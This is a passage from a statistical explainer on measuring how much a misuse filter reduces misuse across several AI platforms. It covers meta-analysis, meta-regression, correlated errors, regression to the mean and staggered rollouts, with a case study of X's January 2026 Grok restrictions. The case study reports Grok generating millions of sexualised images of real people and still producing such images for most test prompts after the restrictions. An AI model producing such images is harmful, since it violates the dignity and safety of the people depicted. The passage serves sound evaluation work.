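Five platforms are too few to estimate either number precisely. A standard method gives 95% intervals of 0 to 0.38 for τ and 0% to 94% for I². Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its training slides that I² is very uncertain when there are few studies. *Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part I* (2025) notes that some statisticians recommend dropping τ² in such cases and averaging as if the true effects were equal. That narrows the pooled estimate's interval by leaving out the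 variation between platforms, which is the hardest quantity to estimate.

With τ² = 0.0041, each platform's weight becomes 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). Adding the same amount to every variance makes the weights more equal, so Platform D's share drops from 43% to 33%. The pooled estimate is −0.18, or 17% less misuse. Its standard error, one divided by the square root of the sum of the weights, is 0.051.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) explains that this can be too narrow with few studies, because it treats the estimate of τ² as if it were exact. The Hartung–Knapp method makes two changes. It multiplies the variance by

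q = Σ wᵢ*(θ̂ᵢ − θ̂₀)² / (k − 1)

where wᵢ* are the random-effects weights, θ̂₀ is the pooled estimate and k is the number of platforms. It also replaces 1.96 with the value from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, q is 1.09 and the multiplier is 2.78, so most of the widening comes from the t-distribution.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal true effects (τ² = 0) | 16% less misuse | 9% to 22% less |
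| Random effects, usual interval | 17% less misuse | 8% to 25% less |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 17% less misuse | 3% to 28% less |
| Random effects, prediction for a new platform | 17% less misuse | 36% less to 8% more |

In the simulations in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026), Hartung–Knapp intervals generally contained the true average close to 95% of the time, and slightly less often in some settings with very few studies. If the estimates happen to lie close together, q can be far below 1, and the interval may be narrower than the usual one. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) describes a simple correction, using 1 whenever q is smaller. Analysts should decide on the correction before they see the estimates.

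The last row of the table is a prediction interval, a range for the true effect on a platform outside the sample. It has to cover both the uncertainty about the average and the variation around it:

θ̂₀ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

With the common choice of k − 2 degrees of freedom, t is 3.18. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that the filter reduced misuse on average and still not know whether it would help on a sixth platform. The prediction also assumes that the sixth platform resembles the first five, so it would not apply to an image generator if the five were all text chatbots.

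### What the weights mean

Platform D has the largest weight because it has the smallest standard error. That error may be small only because the developer found good controls for the platform. A platform that accounts for most of the developer's misuse can have a small weight if no control series closely tracks its misuse.

Suppose Platform B is that platform, and the forecasts give the following numbers of misuse events over 12 weeks.

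| Platform | Events expected without the filter | Events prevented | Share of expected events | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | 600 | 16% | 25% |
| B | 12,000 | 585 | 60% | 18% |
| C | 800 | 264 | 4% | 10% |
| D | 2,800 | 317 | 14% | 33% |
| E | 1,200 | 311 | 6% | 14% |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,077 | 100% | 100% |

The filter prevented about 10% of the total misuse across the five platforms, although the pooled estimate for the average platform is a 17% reduction. The 10% figure is less certain because it depends mostly on the forecast for Platform B. If the platforms' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the change in total misuse runs from a 21% reduction to a 1% increase.

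Weighting each platform's estimate by its expected number of misuse events gives the effect on total misuse. Weighting by conversations would do so only if every platform had the same misuse rate.

A developer may also give some events more weight than others. If each event on Platform C did 20 times as much harm as an event elsewhere, the filter would have prevented about 20% of the total harm. The weight of 20 is a value judgement that no statistical method can supply, and a developer that uses such a weight should publish it with the result.

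Khellaf, Bellet and Josse (2025), in *Federated Causal Inference*, prove a related result for randomised trials. If the trials enrolled different kinds of patients and the treatment works better for some kinds, precision weighting gives a biased estimate of the effect on all the patients together. Weighting by sample size avoids this bias but can increase the overall error. They tested both methods on the records of 8,097 trauma patients at 13 sites, with simulated treatments and outcomes and a true effect of about 0.37. The typical error was 0.12 with precision weights and 1.24 with sample-size weights. Sample-size weights don't account for how noisy each site's estimate is, and a developer that weights by expected misuse takes the same risk with a large platform that has poor controls.

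*Causally-interpretable meta-analysis* (Rott, Bronfort and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection, that the random-effects average doesn't describe any particular group of people. The same is true for platforms. Nobody drew the five platforms at random from a larger population, so θ₀ is the average of a distribution that is mainly a modeling assumption.

The average also depends on what the developer counts as one platform. Suppose the developer splits Platform A into four country versions of equal size, each with an estimate of −0.21 and a standard error of 0.16. If τ² stays the same, their combined weight rises from 25% to 32%, though the data are the same. The developer should define the platforms before seeing the results.

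### Explaining differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression adds a platform characteristic xᵢ to the model:

θ̂ᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Suppose Platforms A, C and E require users to sign in (x = 1), while B and D do not (x = 0). The regression gives β₀ = −0.10 and β₁ = −0.16, so misuse fell by about 10% on the platforms without a sign-in requirement and 23% on those with one. The estimated τ² drops to zero, as if the sign-in rule explained all the real variation.

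The standard error of β₁ is 0.080. Estimating two coefficients from five platforms leaves three degrees of freedom, and a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom gives p = 0.13 and a 95% interval for β₁ from −0.42 to +0.09. The usual test would give p = 0.04. Because q is 0.58, the standard error would have shrunk to 0.060 without the correction that sets q to 1.

An analyst can also easily find a characteristic that seems to explain why the estimates differ. Five platforms can be divided into two groups in 15 ways. With these estimates, two of those divisions show a significant difference at the 5% level on the usual test, and the sign-in grouping gives the strongest result. Platforms differ in many ways, such as language, price, age and audience, so an analyst who looks for a characteristic shared by A, C and E will probably find one. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues say in *Analysing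 data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of heterogeneity reliably. With five platforms, an analyst should test at most one characteristic, chosen in advance, and treat even that result as only a suggestion for later study.

*Causally-interpretable meta-analysis using aggregate data* (Shi, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation comparing three ways to estimate a treatment's effect in a target population from five randomised trials. The trials and the target population all had different mixes of patients, and three patient characteristics changed the treatment's effect. The three methods were ordinary pooling, meta-regression on the trials' average characteristics, and the paper's own method, which also uses each trial's estimates for subgroups such as older and younger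 patients. The simulation covered 16 scenarios with 1,000 repetitions each.

| Method | Average error (bias) | Variance of the estimates | How often the 95% interval contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-effects pooling | 0.03 to 0.08 in size | 0.0003 to 0.0004 | 3% to 69% |
| Meta-regression, three characteristics | up to 0.04 in size | 0.18 to 1.23 | 95% to 98% |
| Shi and colleagues' method | at most 0.002 in size | 0.0007 to 0.0010 | 94% to 96% |

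The outcome was a difference between two probabilities, which must lie between −1 and 1. The meta-regression estimates had a variance of 0.18 to 1.23, or a standard deviation of 0.43 to 1.11, so many were useless and some fell outside this range. The meta-regression intervals contained the true value only because they were so wide. Pooling instead gave precise estimates of the wrong quantity.

The comparison puts both older methods at a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues deliberately fitted an intercept and three characteristics to five trials, which leaves one degree of freedom. They also judged pooling against the effect in a target population, which pooling isn't meant to estimate. Developers can still learn from why the new method did so well. Five trial averages contain little information about which patients benefit, while comparisons between subgroups within each trial contain much more.

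A developer has the individual records, so it could estimate the filter's effect separately for new and established accounts on each platform. Suppose the filter cuts misuse by 30% among new accounts and 10% among established ones. On a sixth platform where new accounts cause 80% of the misuse, the predicted reduction is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. This assumes that new accounts respond to the filter the same way everywhere. Each subgroup also needs its own misuse series and controls, so its estimates will be noisier than those for the whole platform.

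Regressing on averages can also lead to the ecological fallacy, a wrong conclusion about individuals drawn from data on groups. Suppose the filter works better on platforms with more students. The students may be the ones who stop misusing the system, or other users may stop because those platforms also have stricter moderators. Rott and colleagues note that meta-regression on aggregate data always carries this risk.

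Even a precise coefficient would be observational, because the developer didn't choose at random which platforms would require a sign-in. Platforms that require one may also charge money, attract professionals, or ban repeat offenders faster. A β₁ of −0.16 therefore doesn't show that adding a sign-in to Platform B would make the filter work better there. This is true even if each platform's filter effect came from a randomised experiment, because the experiment would randomise the filter and not the sign-in.

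In the lawn study, households that removed more turf saved less water per square foot. Schmitt and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns, but the same pattern could appear even if every square foot of turf saved the same amount, because the area removed is also the denominator of the outcome. Suppose a household also saves 500 gallons a year by taking shorter showers. That adds 1 gallon per square foot to its measured savings if it removed 500 square feet of turf, but only 0.25 if it removed 2,000.

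Households that had exceeded their water budgets before the removal appeared to save more, but part of this may be chance. If a household happened to use an unusually large amount of water in the year before the removal, its forecast is too high, so its estimated saving is too large. The same error would occur if a developer used a platform's misuse rate just before the rollout to explain the filter's effect.

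The intercept is also easy to misread. It is the prediction for a household with every characteristic at zero, and because some characteristics are logarithms, that means a household in a zip code with a median income of $1. Schmitt and colleagues describe their intercept of −17.66 as a baseline saving of around 17 gallons per square foot a month, but their own monthly averages never exceed 2.7. Adding only the income and turf terms, for an income of $90,000 and 1,000 square feet of turf, brings the prediction to about −1.8. Subtracting the average from each characteristic before fitting the model makes the intercept the effect on an average unit.

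### Why a shared error does not average out

All the intervals so far assume that the platforms' errors are independent. Suppose instead that every estimate also contains the same error b:

θ̂ᵢ = θ₀ + uᵢ + eᵢ + b

The pooled estimate is a weighted average with weights pᵢ that add up to one, so

θ̂₀ = θ₀ + Σpᵢ(uᵢ + eᵢ) + b·Σpᵢ = θ₀ + Σpᵢ(uᵢ + eᵢ) + b

Platform-specific errors partly cancel in the sum, but b comes through whole, whatever the weights. If b is independent of the other errors and has a standard deviation of 0.10, the variance of the pooled estimate is

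0.051² + 0.10² = 0.0126

The standard error rises from 0.051 to 0.112, and the 95% interval runs from 33% less misuse to 4% more, so it includes no effect. Adding more platforms like the original five would barely narrow the interval, as the next table shows.

| Number of platforms | Standard error without the shared error | Standard error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.103 |
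| 100 | 0.011 | 0.101 |

The pooled results cannot reveal a bias b that is the same on every platform. Q, τ² and I² depend on the platform estimates only through the differences between them, so b cancels out. The Hartung–Knapp method does not detect b either, because it estimates uncertainty from the spread of the estimates. Close agreement among five platforms may mean that the filter works equally well on all of them, or that the same error affected all five estimates.

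Shared controls are one source of such errors. Suppose Platform F, the developer's one large platform without the filter, has a coefficient of 0.5 in each of the five forecasts, which use the logarithms of the rates. If a jailbreak that works only on Platform F raises misuse there by 20%, every forecast rises by 0.5 × ln 1.2 = 0.09. A filter with no effect would then appear to have cut misuse by about 9% on all five platforms. Cochrane's standards for reviewers cover a similar problem in trials where several treatments share a control group. Counting that group more than once makes the result look more precise than it is.

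The other main source of shared error is a company-wide shock, such as a new model version, a price change or a retrained detector. Control series from outside the company, such as search interest, leave the shock in every platform's estimate. The developer's own untreated platforms can remove it, but there are so few of them that all the forecasts depend on the same ones. Comparing results from both kinds of control shows how much the estimates depend on which kind is used. Different rollout dates can also help, because a brief shock then affects a different part of each platform's post-period.

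### Covariance matrices, clusters and joint models

One remedy is to replace the list of standard errors with a covariance matrix, which also records how the errors on each pair of platforms move together. If the errors come from random movements in the controls, the covariance between platforms i and j is

Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) = Σₘ βᵢₘβⱼₘσₘ²

Here βᵢₘ is the coefficient of control m in platform i's forecast, and σₘ² is the variance of that control's own random movements, averaged over the post-period. If V is the full matrix, including τ² on its diagonal, the best weights are proportional to the row sums of V⁻¹. Two platforms that depend on the same control then together get less weight than two independent ones.

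The individual standard errors may already include some of this noise, because a control that often moves on its own also worsens the pre-period fit. In that case, the only mistake in pooling is treating the errors as independent. If the first-stage errors had a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of platforms, the pooled standard error would rise from 0.051 to 0.076, with the same weights and τ². Correlated errors also make the platforms look more alike, so the true heterogeneity might be larger than the estimate.

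The correlations are hard to estimate. A developer could forecast all five platforms from the same earlier dates, when there was no filter, and see whether the forecasts missed in the same direction. But a year of data contains only a few separate 12-week periods, too few to estimate the 15 distinct entries in a five-by-five covariance matrix. It is more realistic to assume the same correlation for every pair of platforms and report the result for several values, such as 0, 0.5 and 0.8.

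Clustered standard errors let the analyst account for correlated estimates without specifying each correlation. The analyst groups estimates that may share errors into clusters, allows any correlation within a cluster, and assumes independence only between clusters. In the lawn study, the natural clusters would be the 545 households, or the zip codes if neighbours share errors. A developer with 300 business customers in 40 countries could cluster by country. But the method estimates uncertainty from differences between clusters, so it needs many of them. If a new model version affects every platform, all the estimates belong to one cluster, and the method cannot produce a standard error.

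A joint hierarchical model replaces the two stages with one. It describes all the platforms at once and estimates their separate effects and the average together:

yᵢₜ = μᵢₜ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼxⱼₜ + cₜ + θᵢDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

θᵢ ~ Normal(θ₀, τ²)

Here yᵢₜ is the logarithm of the misuse rate on platform i in week t, and μᵢₜ is that platform's own level. The term cₜ is a shock common to all platforms. The indicator Dᵢₜ is 1 once platform i has the filter and 0 before. Unlike the two-stage method, this version uses data from after the rollout to estimate the model, so a wrong assumption about how the effect changes over time can also distort the forecast.

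Tierney, Hellmayr and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate Bayesian dynamic modeling for causal prediction*, develop a joint model that combines the effects on several treated units and updates as new data arrive. *Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products* extends the Bayesian structural time series (BSTS) model to several related series. Either approach can account for the correlation between platforms when estimating the average effect, instead of assuming the platforms are independent.

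A joint model also improves the estimates for individual platforms by pulling each one toward the average, more strongly if it is imprecise. With the numbers above, Platform C's estimate keeps only 15% of its distance from the average, because τ²/(τ² + s²) is 0.0041/0.0266. Its estimated reduction falls from 33% to 19%. Platform D's estimate keeps 53% of its distance. Correcting an extreme result from a noisy platform in this way is sensible, but the size of the correction depends on τ², which can't be estimated precisely from five platforms. In a Bayesian version, the prior on τ will strongly affect the results, so the analyst should report them under more than one prior.

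Whether a joint analysis is worth the extra work depends on how much data each platform has. Khellaf and colleagues found that a simple average of separate estimates can be about as efficient as a joint analysis when every study is large. When some studies are too small to support their own regression, a joint analysis may be the only option. In the trauma data, the typical error was 0.07 with all the records in one regression and 0.12 with precision-weighted averaging. They also show that a joint regression is biased if it ignores differences in the studies' baseline outcomes. Here, including a separate level for each platform avoids that bias. For a developer with five large platforms, a two-stage analysis with an accurate covariance matrix is easier to check. A developer with many small business customers has more to gain from a joint model.

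A joint model cannot always separate the common shock from the filter's effect. If all five platforms get the filter on the same day and there are no untreated series, lowering cₜ by 0.10 from that day and raising every θᵢ by 0.10 fits the data equally well. The split between the two would then depend only on the priors. Untreated platforms or different rollout dates make it possible to separate them, provided the shock affects the platforms to a similar degree.

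All three remedies deal with errors that are as likely to be positive as negative. They don't correct bias, which an older edition of the Cochrane handbook defines as error that would remain, on average, however many times researchers repeated the same study. If each platform gets a retrained detector along with the filter, and the new detector records 10% fewer events for the same amount of misuse, the pooled estimate of −0.18 should be about −0.08, and a larger standard error would not correct it. Misuse that moves to the control platforms would also bias the estimate, as would rollouts that always follow a peak in misuse.

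## Rollout dates chosen in response to misuse

A forecast from the pre-period gives the right counterfactual only if the rollout date doesn't help predict how misuse was about to change. If an analyst already knows Platform A's past misuse rates and all the control series, learning that the developer launched the filter on 1 March should not change the rate the analyst expects for March without it. This premise, the fourth of six, often fails because developers tend to act when misuse has just jumped, and jumps tend to fade. The forecast is then too high, and the analyst wrongly attributes the fading to the filter. The forecast can also be too low, because a developer who hears that someone is about to publish a jailbreak may launch a filter just before misuse would have risen.

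### Regression to the mean

Suppose a developer monitors 20 platforms, each with a normal misuse rate of 32 per 100,000 conversations and independent monthly noise with a standard deviation of 5. The developer adds a filter to the platform with the highest rate one month. On average, the highest of the 20 rates is 1.87 standard deviations above normal, or about 41 per 100,000. The expected rate on that platform the next month is still 32, so a filter that does nothing will seem to have cut misuse by more than a fifth.

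Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly by chance, and the next one tends to be closer to normal. Real spikes last longer than this kind of noise. If a share ρ of the excess survives from each month to the next, the expected rate k months later is

E(Yₜ₊ₖ | Yₜ) = μ + ρᵏ(Yₜ − μ)

where μ is the normal rate. With a normal rate of 32, a rate of 40 at launch and ρ = 0.5, the next three months would average 34.3 without any filter. A before-and-after comparison would show a 14% fall for a useless filter, and a 30% fall for one that really cuts misuse by 19%.

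A BSTS model avoids only part of this error. Its level is not pulled back toward an old average, so any part of a spike that enters the level stays in the forecast. Suppose the level's weekly changes have a standard deviation of 1 per 100,000 and the weekly noise has a standard deviation of 5 per 100,000. Without control series, the model moves its level about 18% of the way toward each new week's rate. If Platform A's rate jumps from 32 to 52 for the last week before the rollout, the forecast is 35.6. If the jump lasts four weeks, the forecast is 43. If misuse then falls back to 32 on its own, a filter that had no effect would seem to have cut it by 10% in the first case and 26% in the second.

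Control series help if the same jailbreak reached them, because their rates will rise and fall too, but they can't correct for a spike on Platform A alone. The analyst can end the pre-period before the spike, which brings the forecast back to 32, but this assumes that the spike was about to vanish. If it came from a jailbreak that would have gone on working, the true counterfactual is 52, and the estimate would show no effect from a filter that cut misuse by 38%, to 32. It is worth reporting the estimates with and without the spike, and checking how quickly earlier spikes on the platform faded when nobody acted on them.

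### Facebook groups that switched on post approvals

Facebook lets group leaders require that they approve each post before other members can see it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, studied 8,767 groups that turned this setting on between March and July 2021 and compared them with 224,635 groups that changed no moderation settings.

The comparison groups had no switch-on date to separate "before" from "after", so the researchers gave each one a pseudo-date, drawn at random from the dates and hours at which the other groups had switched. Both sets then covered the same calendar weeks, so a holiday or a change to Facebook would affect them alike.

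In the four weeks before they adopted the setting, the adopting groups grew faster than the comparison groups and had more and more trouble. The number of posts that leaders deleted spiked on the day of the switch, and the number that members reported spiked the day before. The comparison groups had no such spike before their pseudo-dates. The researchers then matched each adopting group with a comparison group that had looked similar in the first of those four weeks, but the adopters still diverged from their matches over the next three. Given one group of each kind, a classifier that saw only the first week's moderation records would pick the adopter 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With records up to the moment of the switch, this rose to 77%.

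To estimate the effect of post approvals, the researchers matched the groups again, using five days spread over the four weeks and the hours just before the switch. Members of the adopting groups reported about 0.75% of posts before the change and 0.10% afterward. In the matched comparison groups, which made no change, the share also fell, from 0.78% to 0.60%.

That second fall, of 23%, is probably largely regression to the mean, since the matching had selected groups during an unusually bad period. The adopters' share fell by 87%, which is a reduction of 83% relative to the matched groups (0.13 / 0.77 ≈ 0.17). Post approvals had such a large effect that the background fall hardly changes the estimate. If a filter had cut misuse by only 10%, a background fall of 23% would have accounted for most of the apparent improvement.

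The researchers dropped 1,426 adopting groups (16%) because they found no good match for them. These may well include the groups with the sharpest spikes. A developer with five platforms has far fewer possible matches, and may find no untreated platform that had a similar spike.

### Why matching on the pre-period level is not a cure

Choosing a control that had the same misuse rate just before the rollout may not correct for a spike, because two platforms can both have a misuse rate of 40 for different reasons. The table shows two cases in which the filter has no effect.

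| Case | Treated platform: normal, before, after | Control: normal, before, after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer acts on a spike | 30, 40, 30 | 40, 40, 40 | −25% |
| The matching picks a control that is having a spike | 40, 40, 40 | 30, 40, 30 | +33% |

*Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (Zhang, 2026) analyses the first kind of case. The classic example is Ashenfelter's dip: workers' earnings often drop shortly before they enrol in job training and would have partly recovered without it, so the training looks more effective than it is. Comparing trainees with other workers who had the same recent earnings doesn't remove the bias, because enrolment also depends on lasting differences between people. In Zhang's example, those who enrol have higher normal earnings than those with the same recent earnings who don't. For misuse, the direction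 is reversed. If developers act when a platform's misuse rate is high by its own standards, then among platforms with a current rate of 40, the treated ones will tend to be those with a normal rate of 30.

*Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (Illenberger, Small and Shaw, 2019) examines the second case by simulating one treated unit and 40 controls, with four measurements before the treatment and four after. The treatment had no effect, and a correct test would have found one in 5% of the simulations. When the treated unit's true average was one standard deviation above the controls', synthetic control found an effect in 16% of the simulations, and at three standard deviations it found one in 35%. Comparing the treated unit with the average of all the controls found an effect in about 5%, as did matching on the trend before the treatment instead of the level.

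The simulations with the larger gaps are not a fair test of synthetic control, because no sensible analyst would use controls that never come near the treated unit's level. The 16% is harder to dismiss. Illenberger and colleagues also propose a correction that subtracts the expected return to normal. It restored the 5% rate when the noise was normally distributed, but the rate was still 12% when extreme values were more common and correlation over time was strong. The correction also requires estimating each unit's normal level, which is hard to do from four measurements.

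Matching on past outcomes can still be better than not matching. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences When Parallel Trends is Violated* (2025) re-examines a study of 3,841 units with an estimated effect of 0.102. It estimates that matching on background characteristics reduced the bias by 0.025, and that also matching on the earlier outcome reduced it by another 0.026. But *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) proves that if the treated and control units would have moved in parallel without the treatment, matching on the earlier outcome introduces bias.

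A developer can address this by matching on a long history. A one-month spike of 10 raises a 12-month average by only 0.8, so a match on the whole year mostly reflects the platforms' normal levels. Zhang's estimator similarly looks for untreated units that resemble the treated one both in their recent rates and over a long past, but it needs many more than five platforms.

### The restrictions on Grok in January 2026

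X's restrictions on Grok show how hard these problems are when a company acts during an outcry. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account on X posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

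AI Forensics published the only figures that use the same definition before and after the restrictions. Its first report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covers 20,000 images that Grok posted from 25 December to 1 January. A Google model classified 53% of them as showing someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) puts the share on 13–14 January below 10%. That is a fall of at least 81%, or a log rate ratio of −1.67 or lower.

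At least three dates could count as the start of the intervention. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January (Conger and colleagues date this to the 8th) and announced the block on editing pictures of real people on 14 January. It may also have introduced unannounced safeguards between those dates, which is how AI Forensics interprets the low share on 13–14 January. If an analyst used 14 January as the start, most of the fall would be in the pre-period, and they might conclude that the block did almost nothing. Starting at 9 January would attribute the effect of any later filter to the subscription rule.

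The subscription rule probably affected the number of images more than the share showing people in minimal attire. Verified users made 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all of them afterward. If they kept up the same pace and nobody subscribed to continue making images, the total fell by 78%. Together with the fall in the share, this would mean about 96% fewer images of people in minimal attire. The rule also changed who was requesting images, which can change the share even without a filter.

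The outcry makes it even harder to attribute the fall to the restrictions, because it put pressure on X to act and could also have changed what users did. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the next day Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Some users may have stopped because they feared prosecution or had lost interest. Others may have tried the feature only because they had read about it. A forecast from December's data can't separate these changes from the effect of the restrictions.

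Grok also lacks a good control. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Over 24 hours on 5–6 January, Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the next five websites for such content averaged 79. A regression could multiply the sites' rate by 85, but people go to those sites specifically for such images, and the surge on X was a public craze that may have had little to do with demand for the sites. Even slight displacement would also distort the forecast. If 1% of Grok's images moved to the five sites, each would gain an average of 13 an hour, a rise of 17%, and a proportional forecast for Grok would be 17% too high.

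X's restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which run on the same company's technology. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the app still let people make pictures without a subscription. The app is therefore a possible control, but it is also the most obvious place for blocked users to go. For part of the package, comparing countries might work better, because Kapoor reports that X blocked the generation of such images only where they are illegal. Someone who knew where each request came from could compare countries with and without the block, though this would estimate only the effect of that one rule.

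Later tests suggest that the measures worked on X but not in the app. Conger and colleagues report that Grok's X account largely ignored requests for bikinis after the announcement, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot itself with photographs of themselves and each other. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. The fall could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3, even if every prompt is treated as independent. Like all refusal tests, these don't measure how often users attempt to make such images.

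The prevalence of about 3% that Fontana and colleagues measured in February and March is not a valid continuation of the AI Forensics series, because they counted conversations instead of images, and only those in which Grok met an explicit request for sexualised imagery of a real person. AI Forensics could count a harmless beach photograph that Fontana and colleagues would exclude. Other figures from the weeks around New Year show that the choice of definition matters a great deal.

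| Source of the figure | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in Conger and colleagues | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% of images |
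| Oh, in The Star | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | below 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Explicit request about a real person, which Grok met | about 3% of conversations with an image |

The four figures from before the restrictions range from 41% to 85%. Some of that spread may reflect real growth in the craze, but an analyst who mixed definitions could get a large rise or fall from this table even if behaviour had not changed.

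X's restrictions probably caused much of the fall on its own platform, because Grok began to refuse requests it had previously fulfilled, but two snapshots are not enough to estimate how much of the fall they caused. A small random sample of images from each day between mid-December and the end of January, all labelled by the same model, would at least have shown whether the share dropped on 9 January, fell gradually, or fell just before the announcement.

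### Staggered rollout

A developer that introduces a filter on one platform at a time can use the later platforms as controls for the earlier ones. The simplest estimate is the change in the log misuse rate on the platform that just got the filter, measured from the last month before its rollout, minus the average change on the platforms that don't have it yet.

*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, builds a general method from such comparisons. The method estimates a separate effect in each later period for each group of units that started treatment at the same time, then averages these effects. The controls may be units that are never treated or units that have not been treated yet. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that using units not yet treated gives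 a larger control group and may therefore give more precise estimates.

Each rollout leaves one fewer platform to use as a control. If the filter reaches Platforms A to E one month apart, the developer can estimate its first-month effect on four platforms but its fourth-month effect only on A. If the average effect seems to grow with time, that may only be because the filter works better on A than on the others.

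Many analysts have instead put all the data into one regression, known as two-way fixed effects:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + cₜ + θDᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here aᵢ is a constant for each platform, cₜ is a constant for each month, and Dᵢₜ is 1 when platform i has the filter. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the estimate of θ is a weighted average of all possible comparisons between groups with different start dates. In some of these comparisons, the controls for platforms just getting the filter are platforms that already have it. This causes errors only if the filter's effect changes over time.

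Suppose Platform A gets the filter in month 2 and Platform B in month 3, and nothing else changes. The table gives effects as log rate ratios.

| What happens | A in month 2 | A in month 3 | B in month 3 | Estimate for B, with A as control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer improves the filter on A | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| People on A learn to evade the filter | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 |

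In the first row, A's rate falls by 0.20 from month 2 to month 3 while B's falls by 0.10, so the filter seems to have raised misuse on B by 11%. In the second row, A's rate rises again as people find ways around the filter, and the estimated reduction on B is 39% instead of 26%. This pattern seems quite likely for a misuse filter. A BSTS forecast for B has the same problem if Platform A is one of its control series, so the analyst should remove each platform from the controls on the day it gets the filter.

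Synthetic control needs some adjustment too. An analyst can build a separate weighted average of controls for each treated platform, or choose weights so that the average of the treated platforms fits well. Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Staggered Adoption*, show that the error in the average effect depends on both kinds of fit. Their "partially pooled" method minimises

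ν × (misfit of the average) + (1 − ν) × (misfit of the separate platforms)

where the analyst picks ν between 0 and 1. Suppose one set of weights gives pre-period forecasts that are 1 too high on both Platform A and Platform B, while another gives forecasts that are 3 too high on A and 3 too low on B. The second set fits the average perfectly. But A and B get the filter in different months, when different jailbreaks may be circulating, and the two errors may no longer cancel. If both platforms got the filter on the same day, this would be less of a concern. *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) notes that in that case the theoretical limit on the error does not depend on the separate fits, so it makes sense to set ν to 1.

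None of these methods helps if misuse determines the order of the rollout. If a developer always sends the filter next to the platform with the worst current spike, it will treat platforms where misuse is about to fall and compare them with platforms that are still waiting because their misuse is low. All the platform estimates then err in the same direction. Zhang cites work showing that synthetic control can tolerate some selection on past outcomes when all the treated units start together, but that argument does not directly apply to staggered starts. The developer can avoid the problem by fixing the order and dates in advance and keeping to them even when misuse jumps on another platform. This is hard to do if the jump is serious, and the analysis should identify any platform that gets the filter early for that reason.

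### Gradual rollout within one platform

Developers often switch a filter on for a small share of a platform's users first and raise the share over several weeks. If s is the share of misuse that the filter covers and r is the reduction at full coverage, then

θ = ln(1 − s·r)

On Platform A, with a counterfactual rate of 32 and a full reduction to 26, the rate would be 30.5 at one-quarter coverage and 29 at one-half. If coverage averages one-half over the first eight weeks and is complete for the next four, an analyst who counts all 12 weeks as the post-period will find an average rate of 28. That is a reduction of 12.5%, whereas the filter achieves 19% at full coverage. Excluding the first eight weeks gives the correct 19% but shortens the post-period to four weeks.

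The share s is a share of misuse, which can differ from the share of users. If the filter starts with new accounts, which are half of all users but cause 80% of the misuse, the rate at that stage would already be about 27. The formula also assumes that blocked people don't switch to an account without the filter.

*Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) covers treatments that vary in strength and whose past strength may still affect outcomes. It recommends comparing units that started at the same level of treatment. If Platform A had been trialing the mitigation on 10% of its users before the main rollout, its best controls would be platforms whose trials stayed at 10%.

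Official dates can be misleading even when a company seems to act all at once. On 29 June 2020, Reddit announced bans on about 2,000 forums. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) covers regular users of 15 of them over the seven months on each side of that date. It estimates that 15.6% of these users left Reddit and that the toxicity of the rest fell by 4.1%. But its data contain no comments in the 15 forums after May, and activity had already slowed in April. About a quarter of the regular users had belonged to r/The_Donald, where activity stopped within weeks of the restriction in February. For these users, much of the "before" period came after they had lost their forum, so the estimates may miss changes in behaviour before June.

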